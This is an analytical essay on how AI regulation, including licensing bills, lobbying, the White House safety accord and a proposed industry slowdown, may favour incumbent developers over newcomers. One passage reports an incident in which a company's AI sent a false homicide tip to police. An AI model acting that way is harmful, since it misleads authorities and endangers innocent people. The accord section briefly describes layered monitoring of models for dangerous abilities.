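Warner's July bill is closer to registration than to licensing. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a company would register its model before release and give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, including the weights. The NSA would then offer guidance, which the company could ignore. The NSA could not block a release, but the bill sets no deadline for its guidance.

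The penalties could still be dangerous for a small company. One that failed to give the NSA access in time would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. It would get seven days to fix the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access, but a company that had published its weights could not withdraw them. Because the bill has no compute or revenue threshold, a start-up might not know whether it was covered until it had tested its model's abilities.

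The FRONTIER Act gives newcomers more protection. Its heavier duties would apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending tests, so a company like Safe Superintelligence would be exempt from them while it had no product to sell. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Developers that meet both tests when the law passes would get a year to comply, while later ones could get as little as 90 days. Later developers would have known the rules for longer, so the extra time for incumbents is less of a privilege than it looks.

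Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a review by a licensed auditor. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risk well enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That would give auditors a reason to be careful, and perhaps to avoid developers with unfamiliar methods.

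A draft by Senate negotiators would go further by letting the federal government block unsafe models, and would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on a text by late September, and any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to permanently ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and to create a new department to police the industry. A ban would stop both incumbents and newcomers from building such systems, but companies could keep selling their existing models.

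### Harm that nobody can undo

The best reason to require approval is that some harm is permanent. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, withdrawing the model will not stop the outbreak. Senator Mark Warner has compared testing before release to safety standards for drugs and cars (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). But in the United States, a drug company needs FDA approval before it can sell a new drug, while a carmaker certifies its own cars and the government can order a recall if they prove unsafe.

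A developer that runs a model on its own computers can recall it by switching it off, but it cannot recall published weights, because people will have made copies. The argument for requiring approval before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models with dangerous abilities.

Dickinson would rely mostly on general laws, such as those that let victims sue for damages. This leaves developers free to experiment and makes them pay for any harm they cause. But a start-up with $50 million cannot pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Requiring insurance could help with accidents that insurers can price, but would be less useful for a disaster that has never happened or that would bankrupt the insurer.

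In ARI (2026), a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The coalition did not trust AI companies to set the standards, so it wanted the government to do so. The government would still need expertise, much of which is inside the companies. Warner's July bill would put experts from AI developers on the board that decides which abilities count as dangerous. They could not vote on matters that would directly and materially benefit their employers, but that rule might not cover a test that suited every large developer.

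Licensing could also eliminate some of the open models that newcomers depend on. Suppose a regulator requires every licence holder to monitor its users and withdraw a model if something goes wrong. A company that publishes its weights can do neither, so the rule would effectively ban open release. Start-ups that now adapt a free model would have to rent one from a larger company or pay to train their own. This problem is hard to avoid, because start-ups need their own copy of an open model to adapt it freely, and the developer cannot recall that copy.

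Delay is a problem for closed models too, because developers keep changing them. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that human reviewers won't keep up, since a system may have changed by the time they finish assessing it. They propose software that would continuously check whether a system complies and fix it when it doesn't. This could make approval much cheaper for small companies, but someone would still have to decide what the software should check and whether its results were reliable.

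### Could regulators do the job?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Neel Guha and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments could make disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing work for AI. Guha and his colleagues doubted that governments had the technical tools or staff for some of these tasks. Licensing is especially demanding because an agency needs both a standard for deciding which models are acceptable and people who can apply it.

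Governments have since gained some of that ability. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested leading models before release, with the developers' agreement. This shows that a public body can hire capable testers and get access to unreleased models, but not that it could refuse a release and defend the decision in court.

Even an excellent test may not settle whether a model is safe enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, examiners would compare a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risks. Suppose the benefits are worth $50 million and a disaster would cost $100 billion. An examiner who puts the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 calculates an expected loss of $100 million and rejects the model. Another who puts it at one in 100,000 calculates a loss of $1 million and approves it. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened.

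When the standard is vague, applicants have to guess what the agency wants, and a company that talks to officials every week can guess better. In August 2026, Senator Mark R. Warner and four Democratic colleagues criticised the Trump administration's oversight of new models as unpredictable and its standards for judging security risks as opaque (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Even a voluntary review can favour incumbents if only they know how to get through it.

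### What makes approval hard for a newcomer

A cap on licenses and a test of "need" are the worst features for newcomers, because either can keep out a company with a safer or better product. None of the bills in the table includes either feature. Without them, the burden on newcomers depends mostly on how long approval takes and how predictable it is.

Suppose a start-up spends $10 million a month and has nothing to sell until its model is approved. A 21-day wait costs it about $7 million, and a wait as long as Stern's extra 7.2 months costs $72 million. If the model becomes obsolete two years after it is ready, the shorter wait takes up 3 per cent of that time and the longer one takes up 30 per cent. An incumbent still earns money from its previous model while it waits.

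A deadline helps only if something happens when the agency misses it. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could generally sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for FDA approval. Applied to AI, the older rule would protect developers from a slow agency, but it could let a dangerous model through because the agency was understaffed. A compromise would be to approve low-risk models automatically at the deadline and require a decision on any model that had failed a published test.

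The cost of licensing also depends on how often a company must apply. Since 2022, American law has let medical device makers get advance approval for planned changes, including updates to AI software. A similar rule for general-purpose models would spare developers a new review for every routine improvement. But if it applied only to already licensed models, incumbents could update their products quickly while newcomers waited for a first approval.

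Fees are easier to adjust. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug that needs clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. An AI regulator could offer the same waiver and pay for the first test of each new type of model, which would also benefit later applicants. If the regulator published its tests and kept to a firm deadline of a few weeks, licensing would probably delay a well-funded newcomer far less than the more than two-year freeze on new power connections around Columbus.

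## Rules shaped by the companies they cover

A company that helps write a rule, as AI developers could under Senator Warner's July bill, may shape it to favour itself. It might get the government to restrict its competitors, or accept a cost that hurts them more.

### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and that it mostly works to their benefit. Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can supply both, while each member of the public loses too little to fight back. In return the industry can ask for cash, limits on new competitors, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. Stigler thought an industry would often choose limits on new competitors over cash, because cash would attract newcomers who would share it.

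One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned more trucks. The rules reflected the strength of the groups on each side, and the railways did not always get the low limits they wanted.

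Stigler also pointed out that the agency regulating American airlines had not let in a new major carrier since 1938. But Congress began dismantling that system in 1978 over the objections of most big airlines. His theory is better at explaining why an industry wants protection than why it sometimes loses it.

### A cost worth paying

Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), showed how a company can profit from a rule that makes its own product more expensive. Suppose a large AI company has 10 million subscribers who pay $200 a year. A new testing rule costs it $50 million a year, or $5 per subscriber. Each of its small rivals has 500,000 subscribers and pays $10 million a year, or $20 per subscriber. The rivals were only breaking even, so they must raise prices or close.

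The large company can now charge more without losing customers. If Q is its number of subscribers, Δp is the extra amount it can charge each of them and Δa is the rise in its own cost per subscriber, its profit changes by

Q × (Δp − Δa)

If the company can charge $15 more, its subscribers pay an extra $150 million a year. The company spends $50 million of that on testing and gains the other $100 million.

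Salop and Scheffman drew on a dispute in the American coal industry. A small mining company accused the big mines of agreeing with the miners' union on a wage that small mines could not afford. The big mines used more machinery and less labour, so a high wage hurt them less.

The strategy fails if the rule exempts the rivals. In the subscription example, exempt rivals would keep their old prices, Δp would be close to zero and the large company would lose $50 million. The revenue thresholds in the American state laws therefore make those laws of little use against small competitors. A fixed cost is also less useful to the large company than a cost on each sale, because it raises prices only if it drives some rivals out or keeps new ones from starting.

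### The race to regulate first

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) adds timing to the theory. A legislature can set good rules for an established technology before the industry becomes powerful, but nobody yet knows what good rules for AI are. Much of a technology's harm becomes visible only when people use it widely, so regulators have to let the industry grow to learn.

Growth also gives the industry political power. Callander writes that this power depends on how many voters work in the industry and its supply chain, how sympathetic the public is, how much money the industry has, and whether its voters live where they can swing elections. By the time regulators know which rule they want, the industry may be able to block it.

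The first companies in a market are also the first to gain political influence. If a newcomer threatens to overtake them with a different technical approach, they can lobby for standards that favor their own. Newcomers expect this, so they copy the established approach and try to improve on it. The industry then settles on whichever approach it tried first and leaves others unexplored. Economists already knew that an industry can get stuck with an early technology because practice makes that technology cheaper. Callander sees no such benefit when the lock-in comes from lobbying.

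Callander suggests two remedies. A legislature could give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry is strong enough to choose its own regulator. Naming a single agency early would also stop companies from seeking out a friendly one. The second remedy is to shape the industry so that no company has all the sources of political power, for example by separating the businesses with the most money from those with the most jobs. Companies with different interests would then lobby against each other and reveal information about the technology that a united industry would withhold.

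The chapter is an argument without data, and its only evidence about a real industry is that cryptocurrency firms became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections. The claim about technical lock-in would be hard to test, because newcomers have good commercial reasons to copy an approach that works and suits the available chips and software.

The first remedy may also be weaker than it sounds. Callander suggests that finance would look different if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the misconduct of the 2000s, not after. But in 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau to stop most of its work, so an agency that resists the industry may not survive a president who supports that industry.

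### What AI companies lobby for

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences government. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. They worried mainly that AI would be regulated weakly, with the wrong priorities, or not at all. The group was small and the interviews predate most current laws, but they suggest that capture in AI may differ from capture in Stigler's airline example. When an industry blocks a rule, newcomers remain as free as incumbents, and the public bears the risk.

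The fight over state AI laws is an example of companies trying to shape the rules that cover them. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate rejected almost unanimously. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, say that AI companies and their investors had argued for years that a patchwork of state rules is too hard to follow, which was the idea behind the ban. They reply that makers of cars, toys and drugs manage with local rules. That is convincing for a company the size of Google, but a patchwork is harder on small companies unless the states exempt them, as the frontier laws mostly do.

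American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta about $26 million. Even Meta's total is close to the $22.5 million that a final training run of 10^25 operations might cost. The totals cover all of a company's lobbying, which for Meta includes much besides AI, and they do not show whether the company sought stricter or looser rules.

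Companies have often opposed rules that a simple theory of capture predicts they would welcome. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required safety plans and yearly audits for models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Hardly any start-up could have met those thresholds. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Anthropic cautiously supported it after amendments, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Salop and Scheffman's condition helps explain the opposition, because the bill would have raised the leaders' costs but not those of most of their smaller rivals.

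The industry is also divided in elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers that included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. This is roughly the split Callander hoped for, though it arose without regulators' help.

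Some companies ask for rules that would bind them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessments and incident reports (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the same debate that "we don't need any new laws". Nvidia sells chips to both established AI developers and newcomers, so it has little to gain from a rule that keeps new developers out.

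### Gaining from a rule proves little

A company can gain from a law it opposed, so its gain is not evidence that it designed the law. Google and Facebook both lobbied against the GDPR, yet vendors they owned gained market share after it took effect.

A company can also support a good law for selfish reasons. In the 1980s DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. It came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it was better placed than many competitors to develop and sell substitutes. The limits were good for DuPont, and the ozone layer is now recovering. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between self-interested and principled supporters of a law "bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which benefited both the people who sold alcohol illegally and the people who thought drinking was wrong.

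A sincere safety advocate can also propose a rule that adds no safety and shuts out newcomers, so it is more useful to ask what each provision does than who supports it. A test that catches dangerous models may be worth having even if it helps the leading developers. If a charity proposed that every developer employ 50 safety staff, whatever it builds, the requirement would still be suspect.

Motives still matter in deciding how far to trust a company's evidence. A proposal is more credible if the company pays to comply with it before its rivals have to, or accepts it in a form that exempts smaller competitors. Anthropic's support for SB 53 meets the second condition. That support could also have helped the company's reputation or made a harsher law less likely, and outsiders cannot tell these reasons apart.

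### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day an objection blocked Warner's security bill in the Senate. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

The companies had largely shaped the accord themselves. Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. According to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Huang gathered support for it. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders did not sign the accord, although they attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

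The text runs to fewer than 400 words. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do during training and use, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
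- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a plan for its controls by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the companies also committed to "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027. They will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

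The accord places little burden on the signatories. They were already taking some of its steps or had promised to, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It has no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies decide how much oversight they get. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the companies had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

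A voluntary promise by six companies cannot keep a seventh out of the market. Newcomers face a greater risk from the signatories' further commitment to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The terms that Mascellino describes do not give a later company, or anyone who speaks for the public, a seat at those meetings.

Voluntary standards can become compulsory in several ways. The accord suggests that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. Large customers might refuse to buy from a developer that does not follow the standards, and a court might treat the standards as evidence of what a careful developer does. The government can also take a firmer position without new legislation. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the police,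 the White House told AI companies that reporting such incidents "is not optional".

The rules may come soon. The White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The signatories' first internal standards are due about two weeks before that deadline and could easily become the starting point for the rules. That would be close to Callander's prediction that the first companies in the market write the first draft of the rules. The task force could reduce this risk by publishing the standards as drafts, inviting comments from smaller developers, and asking for results, such as a model that resists theft, without specifying the method.

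### A slowdown agreed among rivals

Two weeks before the accord, the leaders of four of those companies had backed a more ambitious proposal. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers should slow the pace of frontier AI. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown and thought each company should set its own pace.

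Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside each lab with the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that he also hoped the leading labs would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

Antitrust law is an obstacle to that second idea because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to offer customers less. Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump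 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The case for an exemption rests on a problem that no company can solve alone. Suppose two developers could each make a model safer by testing it for another six months. If both wait, each loses $1 billion in sales. If only one waits, it loses $5 billion because its customers move to the other. Each might accept the smaller loss for the sake of safety but not the larger one, so without an agreement neither waits. If an untested model could cause a disaster, competition, which usually protects the public, would push both companies to take risks that also fall on many people who are not customers of either.

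Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. But he accepted that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers would pull ahead.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few labs from one country would decide how fast everyone's technology could advance. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

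AI companies can already coordinate a good deal without an antitrust exemption. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the coal dispute that Salop and Scheffman drew on, the Supreme Court held that competitors may jointly lobby the government for a rule even if they want it to hurt their rivals, but that a private agreement to impose costs on those rivals can be illegal. AI companies may therefore lobby together for a law that slows everyone down. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

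But the companies do face legal risk. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. The subscribers did not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise against a meeting about dangerous abilities while such a case is open. That supports a narrow waiver much more than a broad one that lets the companies set the pace themselves. Even a narrow waiver should require a government official to attend, bar discussion of prices and customers, and expire unless the government renews it.

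A slowdown would not necessarily hurt newcomers. It depends on which limit the companies choose and whom it binds. Suppose a leader uses ten times as much computing in its training runs as an entrant, and both would otherwise quadruple their runs every year:

| Limit | Time for the entrant to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| Leader may only double its runs each year | 3.3 years |
| Everyone may only double their runs each year | Never |
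| Nobody may exceed the leader's present level | 1.7 years |

A limit that applies only to the leaders helps a new entrant, provided the entrant can still raise the money. A fixed ceiling helps the entrant even more. If every company faced the same limit on its rate of progress, a leader that was ten times ahead would stay ten times ahead for as long as the limit lasted. Such a rule would treat both companies alike but still protect the leader, much as grandfathering protects an old factory. Amodei's essay proposed limits on the rate of progress. If a government ever approves such limits, it could avoid most of this effect by applying them only to developers at the frontier, so that others could catch up.

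## How long early advantages in AI could last, and who would bear them

Early advantages in AI last longer when they are tied to buildings, power lines and contracts than when they are tied to models. Developers replace models within months, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT about two years after releasing it. The buildings, power lines and contracts last for decades, so advantages tied to them are more like the low tax assessment that a California house can keep for half a century.

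### Land and models

Land is fixed in supply and does not wear out. A newcomer who wants a shop on a busy street has to get the site from an existing owner. As the city grows, the site becomes more valuable, and under Proposition 13 the tax privilege grows too. The yearly saving on the $200,000 home in the earlier example rises from nothing to $7,864 by year thirty.

A privilege attached to an AI model usually loses value as customers move to newer models. If an exemption saves a chatbot's developer $10 million in the first year and the saving halves every year, the total can never exceed $20 million, and $15 million of it arrives in the first two years. Competitors can also train new models, whereas the amount of land on a street is fixed.

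Ranked by how long they are likely to last, the main AI advantages look like this:

| Advantage | Likely life | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for existing general-purpose models in the EU | Two years | The deadline in August 2027 |
| Sales tax saved on one set of servers | About five years | Replacement of the servers |
| EU exemption for private high-risk systems | A few years for a tool built on a chatbot, much longer for a simple scoring model | A significant change in design |
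| State tax agreement for a data centre | Ten to twenty years in Texas, until 2050 for the largest projects in Virginia | The end of the agreement |
| Power contract or grid connection | Twenty years or more | The end of the contract, or new lines and power stations nearby |
| Wording of a statute or a high court's ruling | Decades | A new law or ruling |

Electricity is the closest thing in AI to land. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and no later company can buy that same electricity. The owner of a scarce site can also profit from it regardless of who has the best model. Elon Musk's xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, and part of a second data centre, to its rival Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs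 don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Court rulings can outlast data centres. In 1922 the U.S. Supreme Court exempted professional baseball from antitrust law. In 1972 it called the exemption an anomaly but left it for Congress to remove, and most of it still stands. U.S. rulings on AI and copyright have come mainly from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges. A Supreme Court ruling would last much longer, but it would favour early developers only if it treated past copying more leniently than new copying.

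### The lead changes hands among the same companies

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks AI models by an index that combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. A day later Google took first place with 59, though only selected users had access to its new model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and OpenAI had moved into second place.

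A difference of one or two points means little, and a high score does not guarantee customers. But costs changed just as fast. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of GPT-6 Astra, which had ranked second three weeks earlier, at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. A 5 per cent tax saving is minor in a market where the cost of a given result can fall by 85 per cent in three weeks.

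The companies at the top changed much less than the models. In January, OpenAI led an earlier version of the index, with Anthropic and Google close behind, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. The same three held the top places in November. Google had gone more than seven months without a new model above its cheaper "Flash" class, then released one that scored 23 points higher than its predecessor (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)). This turnover weakens privileges attached to a model but not those attached to a company, such as a tax agreement or a seat at the meetings where the White House accord's signatories will set standards.

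Some newer companies have reached the frontier or come close. xAI, founded in 2023, took first place on the index in July 2025 with Grok 4. Two Chinese companies founded the same year, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have also built strong models. In October 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on one of the index's two coding tests, although it trailed the overall leader by 12 points. All three companies had wealthy backers and started before most AI laws took effect. Their success shows that the market was open to well-funded newcomers, but it is little evidence of how the laws affect new companies.

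Chinese open-weight models put a different kind of pressure on the leaders, because American companies can download them and pay the developer nothing. A tax break gives an American developer little protection against free models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports what two House committees learned from Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

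These models can also shorten a leader's head start. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the committee on China, cites an American developer's test of the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In the test, the model was about as good at building cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The gap across all subjects was wider. In October, the best models with published weights scored 32 on the index, 26 points behind the leader.

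Switching to a free model can be hard to reverse. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees' Republican chairs compare the trend to the spread of cheap Huawei network equipment. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. There may be good security reasons for these restrictions, but they would also shield American developers from some of their cheapest competitors. That protection could be worth far more to the developers than a sales tax exemption.

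### Signs that leads compound

Economic theory gives some reasons to expect a lead in AI to grow. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) explains that a model is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, and that data from its users can help improve it. The essay offers no evidence on how long such leads last, so what has happened to computing power and money is a better guide.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Much of it served outside customers or did other work, such as choosing advertisements. The five developers with the most computing power, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world total.

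A few developers may come to hold most of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent of the total and that their share keeps growing by a third each year. It would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI doubts that the two companies could keep growing at this pace once they used most of the supply, because the world would then have to build chips and data centres much faster.

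Sales help pay for this growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year. That is more than 200 times the estimated $225 million cost of a final training run of 10^26 operations.

Leads would compound fastest if AI sped up AI research, because the company with the best model would then also improve fastest. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's history of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

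In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research all at once. If so, the improvement should slow when that backlog runs out. If AI is doing more of the research, the improvement could continue or speed up. A few months of data from one company is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

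What would compounding do to a small legal advantage? Suppose two developers are equal except that a tax break lets one of them buy 5 per cent more computing. Let k be the factor by which the gap changes each year, on a logarithmic scale, where a fourfold lead counts as twice a twofold lead. After t years, the favoured developer has

1.05^(k^t)

times as much computing as its rival.

| What happens to the gap each year | k | Lead after five years |
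|---|---|---|
| It halves | 0.5 | 0.15 per cent |
| It stays the same | 1 | 5 per cent |
| It grows by half | 1.5 | 45 per cent |

So the same tax break could have a trivial or a serious effect. k may be below 1 among the leaders, since Anthropic had about 70 per cent of OpenAI's data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and was catching up. The gap between those two companies and the rest of the industry seems to be growing. But compounding also enlarges every other difference, and a company with ten times its rival's computing capacity does not need a tax break to stay ahead. A small legal advantage matters most in a close race, or when it secures something scarce, such as electricity.

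### What later generations might pay

A company founded next year is a later arrival, but it does not belong to a later generation. Future generations, for this purpose, are people who are children or not yet born when a rule passes, and so cannot vote on it. The argument that early AI advantages wrong them has four premises:

1. The law gives early developers an advantage that lasts until these people are adults.
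2. The advantage costs them something, through lost tax revenue, higher prices, fewer technical approaches tried or rules they had no vote on.
3. Nothing that the advantage brought about makes up for the cost.
4. They cannot remove the advantage at a reasonable price.

Many advantages end too soon to satisfy the premise about duration. An exemption that ends in August 2027, for example, will not burden anyone born in 2030, but a tax agreement that runs to 2050, a power line or a court ruling might.

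The burden of lost tax revenue falls mostly on people alive now. American states generally have to balance their operating budgets, so if a state gives up $1 billion in sales tax, today's residents pay higher taxes or get fewer services. The burden passes to their children if the state builds fewer schools or borrows the money. If it borrows $1 billion at 4 per cent interest and repays nothing, it owes $3.2 billion after 30 years.

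Electricity costs could last longer. Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion line for a data centre and recovers the cost in equal annual amounts over 40 years. If the data centre leaves after a 12-year contract and no other customer replaces it, the utility's remaining customers would have to pay the other $700 million, including some who were not born when the line was built.

The most lasting harm may be impossible to measure. Callander fears that lobbying by the first companies will tie the industry to their technical approach. If that happens, later generations could have worse technology without knowing that better technology had been possible.

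People have long disputed whether it is unfair to live under laws they never voted on. Thomas Jefferson thought it was, and wrote in a 1789 letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He used mortality tables to calculate that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after that long.

Madison replied that it is fair to pass on some debts because later generations benefit from what the debts paid for. He also warned that if laws expired all at once, property would lose value as the date approached and people would fight over what should replace the laws. He thought that a generation silently accepted a law if it could repeal it but didn't. That argument is weaker if, as Freitas-Groff found, old laws survive mainly because people have stopped thinking about them.

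The main reply to the whole argument is that future generations also inherit the technology and can change the law. The philosopher John Rawls held that each generation should save for the next what it would have wanted earlier generations to save for it. A society that leaves its children powerful AI has probably met that standard, even if it also leaves them a few bad tax agreements.

But the advantage should be credited only with technology that would not have existed without it. If a tax break merely moves a data centre from Ohio to Virginia, later generations would have had the same AI anyway. Even a tax break that speeds up a discovery may do little for them. A cure that arrives in 2031 instead of 2032 helps people who are ill in 2031, but someone born in 2050 would have had it either way.

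How easily later voters can change the law depends on what their predecessors promised. In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown. In 1828 it allowed a second bridge nearby, which would become free within six years, and the first company sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1837 that the charter had not promised a monopoly. Chief Justice Roger Taney warned that a ruling for the company would let old turnpike companies claim protection from railways. The company's case would have been much stronger if the charter had explicitly promised a monopoly, because the U.S. Constitution restricts states from breaking their own contracts. A signed 25-year tax agreement is therefore harder for later voters to undo than an ordinary exemption that the legislature can repeal.

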